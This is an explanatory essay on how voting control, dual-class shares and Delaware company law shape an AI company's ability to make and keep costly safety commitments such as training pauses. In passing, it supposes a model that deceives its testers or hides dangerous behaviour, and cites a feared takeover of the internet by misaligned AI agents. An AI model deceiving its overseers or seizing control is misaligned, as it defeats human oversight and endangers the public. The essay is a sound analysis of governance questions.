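# Corporate control structures and the capacity of firms to make costly safety commitments

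## How votes, ownership and promises work in a company

When a company makes a safety commitment, it promises to give something up to lower a risk, usually a risk to people outside the company. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may have to delay a product, lose revenue or stop a training run halfway. In November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident forced the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"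 in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company's ability to make a costly safety commitment, and to withdraw it later, depends on who holds the votes, who appoints the board and what company law allows.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders supply a company's capital and own a claim on its profits, but they do not run it. Their most important vote is to elect the directors, who together form the board. They also vote on a few other matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document). Many of the largest American companies register in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless its charter provides otherwise. Executives, or officers, do the daily work. Usually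 the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them.

An order to stop a training run would therefore come from the chief executive or, in a serious case, from the board. Shareholders would have no vote on it. Their power is indirect but still the greatest in the company, because holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director, or the whole board, with or without a reason. New directors can then appoint a new chief executive, who can restart the run.

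Anyone who wants to control a company's executives must first control its board, unless the charter expressly gives shareholders the power to choose officers. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, the law firm Hodgson Russ describes a 2015 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers themselves. The court reasoned that choosing officers is among the directors' most important functions.

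A controlling shareholder is a person or body with enough votes to decide most shareholder matters, usually including who sits on the board. More than half the votes is enough, but a smaller share will often do, because the other votes are spread among many holders, some of whom never cast them. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put effective control at about 30%. If one holder has 30% of the votes and holders of another 50% turn up, a majority of the votes cast is anything above 40%, so the large holder needs just over a fifth of the other votes cast. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) likewise describes stakes from the 20s to the low 30s per cent as carrying tremendous influence, and notes that mutual funds rarely hold more than 20% of an American public company. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance*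 (2025), a Delaware statute passed in 2025 limits the term "controlling stockholder" to those with at least a third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board.

Removing a director between elections takes a majority of all the votes, including those that nobody casts. A shareholder with 30% of the votes who wins every annual election may therefore still lack the votes to remove the board mid-term.

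Two other rules can keep a shareholder with a majority of votes from controlling the board. A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A company may also stagger its board, dividing the directors into as many as three groups whose terms end in different years. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, which in practice means serious misconduct or neglect. Someone who bought every share of a company with three equal groups might need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

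### How a small owner can hold most of the votes

In the simplest company, each share carries one vote, so a shareholder's voting rights match their cash-flow rights, meaning their share of the company's profits and losses. Dual-class companies separate these rights by issuing two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. Founders or other insiders typically keep the class with more votes. The usual argument for this arrangement is that it shields founders with a long view from short-term market pressure, and the usual objection is that it weakens accountability (Reuters, *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX*, 2026). Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that the proportion of American companies listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, and that venture-backed, founder-led technology companies account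 for most of the recent wave.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a company has special shares with k votes each and ordinary shares with one vote each, and both kinds have the same claim on profits. One holder owns all the special shares and nothing else, and they make up a fraction α of all the shares. For every share in the company the holder then has kα votes and everybody else together has 1 − α. The holder's fraction of the votes, v, is

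v = kα / (kα + 1 − α)

A holder has a majority when v exceeds one half, which happens when kα > 1 − α, or α > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per special share, a holder needs more than 1/11 of the company, or about 9.1%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares. A controller with 91 special shares casts 910 votes, and the public casts 909 with its 909 ordinary shares.

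| Votes per special share (k) | Fraction of all shares above which the holder has a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 70 | 1.4% |

The 18.2% that Bebchuk and Kastiel give for a ratio of five to one appears to be a slip. Ten to one was the most common ratio among the 122 controlled dual-class companies they examined, but American exchanges set no upper limit. Lyft and Pinterest went public at twenty to one, and the games company Zynga gave its founder 70 votes a share.

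The control gap is a holder's share of the votes minus their share of the profits and losses, v − α. At the ten-to-one threshold it is about 41 percentage points. A founder who sells shares loses control slowly. When k is 10, a founder who is down to 5% of the company still has 34.5% of the votes, which is above Delaware's one-third line.

Non-voting shares widen the gap further. If every share outside the founder's hands carries no vote, k is in effect infinite, and any holding gives the founder complete control. Companies more often add non-voting shares to an existing structure. If the company with 1,000 shares raises capital by selling 1,000 new non-voting shares to the public, the controller still casts 910 votes against 909, but now owns 91 shares out of 2,000, or 4.6% of the company.

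A founder's share of the votes can grow without the founder buying more shares, because special shares commonly turn into ordinary ones when sold. Suppose a founder holds 60 special shares with ten votes each, early investors together hold another 60, and the public holds 880 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has 600 of 2,080 votes, or 29%. After the early investors sell, their former shares carry 60 votes instead of 600, and the founder has 600 of 1,540 votes, or 39%.

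Some company charters guarantee a group a fixed share of the votes or board seats instead of setting a number of votes per share. The Ford family is entitled to 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company however much of the company it owns, and in early 2015 it owned 1.78%. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the directors. A sunset clause, by contrast, ends special voting rights after a set time or event.

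### Who pays for a cautious choice

Suppose a company delays a product for safety reasons, at a cost of C. A controller who owns a fraction α of the company bears αC, and the other shareholders bear (1 − α)C. If the delay costs $2 billion and a controlling founder owns 10%, the founder loses $200 million and the other shareholders lose $1.8 billion, though the founder alone made the decision.

Most of the benefit of a safety commitment goes to people other than the company's shareholders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few of the victims would own shares in the company that built the agents. Unless a court made the company pay for the damage, its shareholders would bear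 only a small part of the harm, so they would gain only a small part of the benefit of preventing it.

Economists explain why a controller would accept the cost by pointing to a private benefit, something the controller gains and the other shareholders do not. Bebchuk and Kastiel call this benefit B. A controller who owns a fraction α of the company and stands to gain B from an action that lowers the company's value by ΔV will take it when αΔV is less than B, or equivalently when ΔV is less than B/α. With a private benefit of $100 million, a controller who owns 25% of the company will accept a loss of up to $400 million, and one who owns 5% will accept a loss of up to $2 billion. The acceptable loss rises faster as the stake gets smaller. A fall from 30% to 25% adds about $67 million to it, while a fall from 10% to 5% adds $1 billion.

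Bebchuk and Kastiel mean this as a warning to investors, and most of their examples are unflattering: self-dealing, empire building, and staying on as chief executive too long. They also include a strategy that "would move the world in a direction that the controller favors". A founder who halts a training run out of fear for the public fits that description, and the inequality has no term for the founder's motive.

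A founder who controls a company but owns only a small share of it bears little of the cost of sacrificing profit, whether the aim is safety or something reckless. Suppose the founder values being first at $100 million. Skipping three months of tests would secure first place, but the company could expect to be $1 billion worse off once lawsuits and lost customers are weighed against early sales. With 25% of the shares, the founder would bear $250 million of that loss and would run the tests, but with 5% the founder would bear $50 million and would skip them. Now suppose the founder instead values preventing an accident at $100 million, and calling off the launch would cost the company $1 billion. The founder would go ahead with the launch if they owned 25% and call it off if they owned 5%.

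If a controller wants only money, the size of their stake, α, does not affect the decision, because they compare α times the gain with α times the loss and α cancels. The control gap magnifies whatever the controller wants apart from money, so a great deal depends on one person's character and judgement. The dollar value of the stake also matters, because people respond to the sum they could lose and not just to the fraction they own. Five per cent of a trillion-dollar company is $50 billion, and a founder may feel they have to be careful with it.

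In a widely held company, which has no controlling shareholder, the chief executive owns little of the stock but knows that shareholders who dislike the cost of a safety delay can change the board. A majority owner can't be removed but bears most of that cost. A controller with a small stake can't be removed either, and bears little of it. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) argued in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* that separating control from cash-flow rights could impose far larger costs on investors than ordinary majority ownership does. The same separation gives one person unusual power to spend other shareholders' money on safety.

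### Freedom to act and commitment

Voting control lets a founder make a safety decision over directors' objections, but it doesn't bind the founder to that decision. Suppose a founder with 55% of the votes runs an AI company as its chief executive. Tests show that a model in training is deceiving its testers, and the founder halts the run. The next day a rival announces a better model, and the founder restarts the run. Some directors object to the expense of halting and others to the danger of restarting, but the founder can replace any of them.

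This founder has freedom to act, meaning the power to make a costly choice now without being overruled or removed, but lacks commitment. A commitment is a promise that stays in force after the promisor would prefer to drop it, because breaking it is costly or needs someone else's consent. The founder's 55% protected Monday's decision but gave nobody a way to prevent Tuesday's. The chief executive of a widely held company, with a nervous board and impatient investors, may have little freedom to act but can still make a commitment by signing a contract with a customer not to release a model before an outside laboratory has tested it. That contract binds the company even after the board replaces the chief executive.

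The most direct way to make a promise binding is to require another party's consent. Our founder could create a class of shares that elects its own directors, give those directors extra votes on the board (Delaware law permits both) and hand the shares to somebody independent, so that restarting a run would need their agreement. The promise is only as strong as that person's independence. It does not bind the founder if the founder can replace the person whose consent is needed or has enough votes to rewrite the charter.

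A penalty deters a company from breaking a promise by making the breach expensive, but it deters less when the control gap is large. If the company must forfeit $1 billion for breaking its word, a founder with 10% of the shares loses $100 million. The small stake that makes a halt cheaper for the founder also makes it cheaper to break the promise. To cost the founder as much as it would cost a sole owner, the penalty would have to be ten times as large or fall on the founder personally.

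Delay gives other people time to object and the promisor time to reconsider. A staggered board delays a new majority holder in this way. Anthropic adopted a rule with a similar effect on a trial basis in November 2026. It waits 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so for now Anthropic can end the waiting period on its own.

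Public verification lets customers, employees, regulators and rivals see when a company breaks a promise and respond, though it doesn't prevent the breach. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company accept embedded evaluators. These outside assessors would have continuing access similar to an employee's and would check, among other things, whether the company keeps its commitments. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee.

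The public benefit corporation is one of two legal designs that try to give a stated purpose some standing inside the company. It is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. This gives directors more freedom to accept a cost, a point the Delaware Court of Chancery first addressed in a decision covered in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). But the duty is a weak commitment, because under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the people the purpose is meant to protect. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that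 is less.

A mission guardian is a body other than the investors, such as a trust or foundation, that holds power over the board in order to protect a stated purpose. At least on paper, the company then needs another party's consent to depart from that purpose. The term comes from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) by Fried and Reiter, who are wary of such bodies because guardians answer to nobody. They measure accountability to investors by whether investors can replace the guardians. If investors have this power, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", they face less risk of being ruined by the guardians, but the guardians are less able to hold the company to its purpose.

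### Pauses, pacing and rivals

Two kinds of promise dominate the discussion of AI companies in 2026. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI models. Pacing means slowing how fast AI capabilities improve, without halting development. In a June post quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Quartz (2026) described the proposal as a joint mechanism for developers and governments. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei favours pacing and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then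 build the technology first.

Both proposals involve several companies at once because a charter binds only the company that adopts it. A company that holds back alone bears all of C, while its rivals can still create the danger it was trying to avoid. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that a guarded company gives up, and conclude that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good. Amodei is more hopeful that one company's example can spread. He says recruits who choose a company for its responsible practices put pressure on its competitors to copy those practices.

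It is also easier for an outsider to catch a company breaking a pause than breaking a promise to pace its work. A company breaks a pause when it resumes training. Under pacing, it keeps training and releasing models throughout, so an evaluator needs some estimate of how fast it would otherwise have gone to tell whether it has slowed down. A fixed waiting period avoids part of that difficulty, since anyone with access to the training records can count 14 days.

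## What research finds about companies with a controlling shareholder

Researchers give two main explanations of why founders want to keep control. Some think founders need control to carry out plans that investors do not yet believe in, while others think it lets founders benefit themselves at the other shareholders' expense. Both explanations are about profits, but they have different implications for a founder who wants to give profits up.

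### Control as protection for a founder's vision

A founder who keeps a large block of shares has much of their wealth in one company, a risk that most investors avoid. The founder could instead sell the shares, spread the money across the stock market and run the company for a salary. Goshen and Hamdani argued in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders choose not to do this because investors with control could stop a plan before it produced returns.

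The argument holds only if the founder sincerely believes that the plan will earn more than a normal market return and investors can't confirm that it will. The founder may have no evidence to show them, or both sides may interpret the same facts differently. The plan must also take years, during which investors who see a missed deadline can't tell whether bad luck, a bad idea or a lazy founder caused it. Finally, if the plan succeeds, the founder and the investors split the profits in proportion to the stock they own.

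Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. Investors also controlled his second company, and they replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. As Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge, the example doesn't prove that founders know best, since Cadillac did well without Ford.

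Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), as described in Adams and Ferreira's survey, model the idea as a founder's choice between two projects. One shows its quality quickly, while the other is worth more but looks disappointing at first. If every share has one vote, disappointing early results can set off a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick project. Giving the founder extra votes removes that risk, but it also lets an untalented founder put in little effort. In the model, founders with strong reputations choose dual-class shares in industries where slow projects are worth the most.

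Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement protecting founders whose vision is right will also protect those who are mistaken. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a founder may also pursue a fanciful plan because it increases the founder's own impact, leaving the company exposed to the risk. Investors who cannot judge the plan will also struggle to tell why the founder is pursuing it.

The premise about sharing profits is the theory's weak point for safety commitments. The theory works well for a founder who delays a model because an accident would ruin the company, since all the shareholders gain if the company survives, but it does not fit one who delays it to protect strangers and expects shareholders to end up poorer. Goshen and Hamdani assume that founders value control only for its effect on returns. Their main analysis also concerns controllers who own most of the shares as well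 as most of the votes, and so would bear most of the cost of a mistake.

### Control with little at stake

Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about controllers who own only a small share of the company. In their model, a controller who owns a fraction α of the company and stands to gain a private benefit B will accept a loss to the company of up to B/α. Their argument assumes that nobody can remove the controller, that the controller can gain something the other shareholders don't, and that the law leaves the controller enough discretion to pursue that gain.

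The danger can grow after a company lists, because controllers sell shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governance documents of 122 controlled dual-class companies and found that a substantial majority would allow the controller to keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and a sizeable fraction with less than 5%. The two founders of Snap, which makes Snapchat, each owned about 18% after its 2017 listing and could have sold down to 1.4% without losing control.

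A small stake also makes a controller harder to buy out. Suppose a founder would lose benefits worth $100 million by giving up control. A founder with 25% of the shares would reject any offer that adds less than $400 million to the company's value, and one with 5% would reject any offer that adds less than $2 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel count this as a cost to investors. It could also protect a safety commitment, because a buyer who wanted to speed up a cautious AI developer would have to pay much more for control.

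Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reply that controllers keep most of their wealth and their reputations in the company, and that none of them tries less hard because their stake has fallen from 51% to 45%. That is probably true, but Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula also implies only a small change. With a private benefit of $100 million, such a fall raises the loss a controller would accept from $196 million to $222 million, and the large increases come when the stake is below 10%.

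In a more surprising reply, Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) found that separating votes from profits can make a controller easier to replace. Suppose a more capable buyer wants to run a company with one vote per share. The buyer must purchase a large block from the founder, who knows more about the company's value and may hold out for too high a price. If control takes fewer shares, the two sides have less to bargain over and the deal is more likely to go through. Adams and Ferreira explain that this logic is simplest when the founder gets no private benefits from control, whereas Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about founders who do get such benefits.

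### How common dual-class listings are

In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counted 37 dual-class companies (41%) among the 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025. Adams and Ferreira put the figure at about 35%, although they started from Ritter's database.

The figures differ because they cover different companies. Ritter includes any company with two or more classes of shares. Adams and Ferreira leave out companies with an "Up-C" structure, in which the earlier owners hold their stake through a partnership, usually for tax reasons. They also apply several smaller filters. Removing an Up-C company with two share classes lowers both the dual-class count and the total by one. If nine of Ritter's 37 dual-class companies were Up-Cs, for instance, removing them would leave 28 out of 81, or 35%.

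The choice of which companies to count matters even more over longer periods. For 2013 to 2025, Adams and Ferreira's figure is 26% for ordinary operating companies and 42% for all listings, including shell companies that list to buy another business.

Counting companies also understates how much of the market's value is in companies with unequal voting rights, because dual-class companies tend to be large. About half of the technology companies that listed in 2025 had dual-class shares, but those companies made up close to 95% of the group's market value.

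### Company value and returns

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) built the first comprehensive dataset of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the rights to profits. Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, was higher where insiders had rights to a larger share of the profits and lower where they held a larger share of the votes.

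Bebchuk and Kastiel treat this as strong support for their theory, but Adams and Ferreira are more doubtful. Companies choose their own share structures, so the kind of founder who asks for extra votes may affect a company's value in other ways. Gompers and his colleagues tried to correct for this using traits that predict dual-class shares, such as a person's name in the company's name. But such a name also suggests that a founder or family is still involved, which may itself affect value. After the correction, the effect of votes almost disappeared, while the effect of profit rights mostly remained, though the statistical evidence for it was weak. This gives Bebchuk and Kastiel some support, because their inequality depends on the controller's share of profits, not on votes.

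Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied how insiders used company money at up to 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. They divided the insiders' share of the votes by their share of the profits. Where this ratio was higher, outside shareholders valued each dollar of company cash less, chief executives earned more, investors reacted worse to acquisitions, and large capital projects added less value. The researchers did not correct for the fact that companies choose their own structures. Their ratio also combines voting power with the share of profits, so insiders with 60% of the votes have a ratio of 1.5 if their share of the profits is 40% and 3 if it is 20%, though their voting power is the same.

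Later studies suggest that dual-class companies start with a valuation premium and lose it as they age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) paired 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies. From the seventh year, they traded at a discount. Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. Kim and Michaely (2019) studied 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and also found an early premium that faded. These companies fell behind on innovation and labour productivity as they aged.

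An episode in 1930s Belgium comes closer to an experiment. The stock exchange tried to shame dual-class companies by printing asterisks beside their names, one for those that had started out dual-class and two for those that had switched later. Parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that investors in the companies that had switched later reacted very badly to the asterisks and welcomed abolition. Investors in the companies that had started out dual-class ignored the asterisks and slightly disliked abolition. Adams and Ferreira question some of the statistics and conclude that research as a whole has not settled whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value.

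Ritter's data on returns look more favorable for dual-class companies, at least in technology. The last column compares each group with companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies listing in 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
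| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

These returns start from the closing price on the first day of trading, which already reflects any discount investors apply to shares with weak votes. The dual-class technology companies did better than their first buyers expected, but that does not show that unequal votes were the reason.

### How long founders stay in charge

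Adams and Ferreira studied companies that listed between 2000 and 2025 and found little evidence that extra votes keep founders in office, although critics often assume they do. They estimate that a founder who was chief executive at the listing stays in office for 7.25 of the first ten years at a dual-class company and 7.12 at a single-class one, a difference well within the margin of error.

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with matched single-class ones. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others, but takeovers and other transactions explained the whole gap. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones. Chief executives left for other reasons at a rate of 7% to 8% a year in both groups. A takeover may therefore be less likely to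 end a safety promise at a dual-class company, but the chief executive who made it is about as likely as one at a single-class company to leave for other reasons.

*Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, describes founders who resigned as chief executive under pressure despite holding large or controlling blocks of votes. The pressure came from poor results, legal trouble, employees or the public. A founder could face the same pressure if a long safety halt lowered the share price and drove engineers to rivals, so voting control may give less freedom than it appears to. However, founders who resign keep their votes, and some later return.

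### Safety spending and the decision to halt

Adams and Ferreira's survey includes no study of whether dual-class companies spend more or less on environmental, social or safety goals. They cite Pacces (2023) for the view that powerful founders could help with problems such as global warming, but they leave the question open.

Studies of company value are weak evidence about safety commitments, because they measure what a decision does for shareholders. If a founder halted a dangerous training run, and the halt prevented a disaster but cost the company $5 billion, it would count as a bad decision in these studies. Masulis and his colleagues' results suggest that controllers with small stakes use company money in ways outside shareholders dislike. This is some evidence that controllers can act against those shareholders' wishes, but the examples are high pay and poor acquisitions, and a controller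 who spends money on these may have no interest in safety.

Controllers who sell shares may also take more risks. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 American companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Where insiders then sold a meaningful part of their holdings, investment rose and the volatility of earnings increased from unusually low to normal for the industry. This is probably because people with less of their wealth in one company lose less if its risks turn out badly. Shareholders may welcome more risk-taking at a cautious family manufacturer, but it is less welcome at an AI developer whose failures could hurt the public.

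Rotemberg and Saloner (2000) showed in a model that a manager with a strong, known bias towards one strategy can encourage employees to invest in it, because they expect the company to stick with it. By the same reasoning, a researcher might spend years on safety work at a company whose founder is known to favour caution and cannot be removed. The founder's character then partly substitutes for a binding promise, but only for as long as the founder continues to favour caution.

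All of these results apply only partly to AI developers, because the companies studied were different. Family and media businesses dominated the dual-class companies of 1995 to 2002, while today's AI developers are young and led by technologists. The closest match is the young, founder-led companies that Cremers and his colleagues found trading at a premium. But that premium reflected the founder's ability to make money over many ordinary decisions. Halting development while rivals continue is a single, very expensive decision that mainly benefits other people.

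### The argument among investors

Investors have objected to unequal votes for a century. The New York Stock Exchange refused to list non-voting common stock from 1926 and restricted dual-class companies until the mid-1980s. Since 1994 the American exchanges have let companies go public with unequal votes but barred them from later reducing existing shareholders' votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel list Vanguard, Fidelity and California's two largest public pension funds among the opponents of unequal votes. Yet Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the companies most investors want to own especially favor the dual-class structure.

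*The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), by the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC, applies the objection to AI. The group argues that social media founders, free from investor oversight, made decisions that harmed the public and led to persistently poor financial results. It considers AI too consequential to leave to a few "founder kings" and urges investors to press for better terms while they still have leverage, before the leading developers go public.

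The financial part of this case is doubtful for young technology companies, given the returns Ritter reports, though it fits better with the studies of older companies. The safety part depends on how investors would use more power. They could restrain a reckless founder, but they could also remove a cautious one, since they would bear most of the cost of a delay. Pension funds with shares in thousands of companies have more reason than most investors to favour caution, because a serious AI accident could damage many of their other holdings.

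Sonnenfeld and Tian defend founder control by pointing to its best examples. They say unequal voting rights let Alphabet's founders keep funding AI research and self-driving cars for a decade while Wall Street analysts pressed them to cut back. They also report that, at more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades, the controller stayed for over 20 years. Choosing the ten best performers is bound to make founder control look good, and Sonnenfeld and Tian themselves say the full record clusters at two extremes, great successes and disasters. Their warning signs include ageing founders who won't give up control, controllers who treat the company's money as their own, and unprepared heirs. Investors can't reliably spot any of these when the company lists, which is when the founder receives the votes.

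Eldar (2023), in *Dual-Class IPOs*, argues that critics should compare founder-controlled public companies with private ones, because many founders would keep their companies private, and under less scrutiny, if they could not keep control after listing. He points to the blood-testing company Theranos, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the office-space company WeWork, all of which had dominant founders and collapsed. When WeWork tried to list with dual-class shares, investors read its filings, questioned its valuation and forced its founder out. Trying to list could expose an AI developer's weak finances in the same way, but Eldar thinks that being public does little to prevent scandals or breaches of the rules. His argument therefore gives investors a reason to accept founder control, but the public can draw little assurance from it that a listed developer will keep its safety promises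 better than a private one.

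## What company law allows: court rulings on giving up profit and binding the board

Delaware law gives directors wide discretion to halt sales of a product for safety, but they need a charter provision or a contract to keep the halt in place after they are replaced. Suppose testers at an AI company registered in Delaware find that its best-selling model sometimes hides dangerous behaviour, and the directors take it off the market for six months at a cost of $200 million a month, or $1.2 billion in all. If a shareholder sues them, a court would have to decide whether directors may give up that much profit for safety. If the shareholders elect a new board in the third month, that board could end the halt unless the charter or a contract prevented it.

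### The business judgment rule

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, but courts do not directly check whether a decision did so. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Chandler (2010), then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* that to overcome this presumption, a shareholder must show that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed or did not act in good faith. Otherwise the court accepts any decision it can attribute to a rational business purpose.

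Courts apply stricter tests in some situations. When directors sell control of the company or adopt a takeover defence, a court asks whether they acted reasonably, a test called enhanced scrutiny. When directors or a controlling shareholder stand on both sides of a deal, they must usually prove that it was fair to the company.

A safety halt normally involves neither a takeover nor a personal gain, so the business judgment rule would apply to the six-month halt. The shareholder could argue that the directors were poorly informed, but would have to show gross negligence, which Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, describes as akin to recklessness. A board that read the test results, questioned the engineers and asked what the halt would cost would easily meet this standard. It could also easily name a business purpose, since a deceptive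 model could bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke a ban. It is enough that a rational person could think the halt will pay for itself. The directors don't have to prove that it will, even if the $1.2 billion turns out to be wasted.

Many charters also protect directors by exempting them from damages for carelessness, leaving them liable only for disloyalty and bad faith. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance calls such provisions customary.

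Directors who kept the model on sale would have almost the same protection. They could say that the risk looked small or that rivals would take the customers, and a court would be just as unwilling to second-guess them.

### A founder who rejects profit as the aim

The *eBay* case concerned craigslist, a classified advertising website that publishes most ads for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. A third shareholder wanted to charge for more of the site and sold his stake to eBay, the online auction company, in 2004. After the sale, Newmark owned 42.6% of craigslist, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%.

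In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its agreement with the other two shareholders allowed. They asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. On 1 January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, took three steps against it:

- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", a takeover defence that in this case stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake as one block.
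- They staggered the board, so that eBay could no longer elect one of the three directors on its own.
- They offered one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave craigslist the first right to buy. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.

Chandler cancelled the rights plan and the share issue but let the staggered board stand. The two men had defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler accepted that they sincerely believed craigslist should not try to maximise shareholders' wealth, and said he admired their wish to serve communities. But he held that they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders, because they had chosen to form a for-profit company and had taken millions of dollars from eBay.

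The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. Because a rights plan is a takeover defence, Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny, which required the directors to justify adopting it. They offered no serious evidence that their culture made craigslist more profitable, and he found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing. He did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements. He added that, under the business judgment rule, courts do not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders.

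That more lenient test would apply to the directors in the six-month halt, but what they said could still damage their case. If the company's founder told the board that the halt would leave shareholders permanently poorer and that this didn't matter, the shareholder would quote the remark as evidence that the directors were not trying to promote the company's value. Holding a majority of the votes would be no defence, since it did not protect Newmark and Buckmaster, who together had 71.6%. A founder who gives a commercial reason for caution is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who openly calls it a sacrifice. A founder who owned the whole company could be as philanthropic as they liked because, as Chandler noted, no one else could object.

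### Harm to shareholders' other investments

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors in 2022, arguing that they had a legal duty to avoid harming their shareholders' other investments. He reasoned that sensible investors diversify, so directors must serve shareholders as owners of the whole market and should avoid profits that cost the wider economy more than they bring in.

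Laster (2024) took the facts in the complaint in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* as true, as a judge must at that stage of a case. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg, who owned 13.6% of the company but held most of its votes, had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have made political discussion less toxic but reduced user engagement. Meta's board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares. McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest because so much of their own wealth was in Meta. If the court had accepted that argument, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were fair.

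Had McRitchie won, a diversified shareholder could have asked a court to find that an AI developer breached its duty by keeping a dangerous model on sale. But Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that one company. Decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court already rested on this assumption, and he was not persuaded that the law should change. He cited the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that directors serving diversified owners might cut output and raise prices at competing companies. That would help the owners' portfolios and hurt the public. (Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, including a joint slowdown in AI.)

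Laster took harm to outsiders seriously but thought company law was a poor way to prevent it. If Delaware made its companies pay for such harm, they could register in another state. He preferred regulation, which Delaware law supports by forbidding directors to knowingly break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain. If a statute required the six-month halt, directors who knowingly kept selling the model would breach their duty of loyalty to the company.

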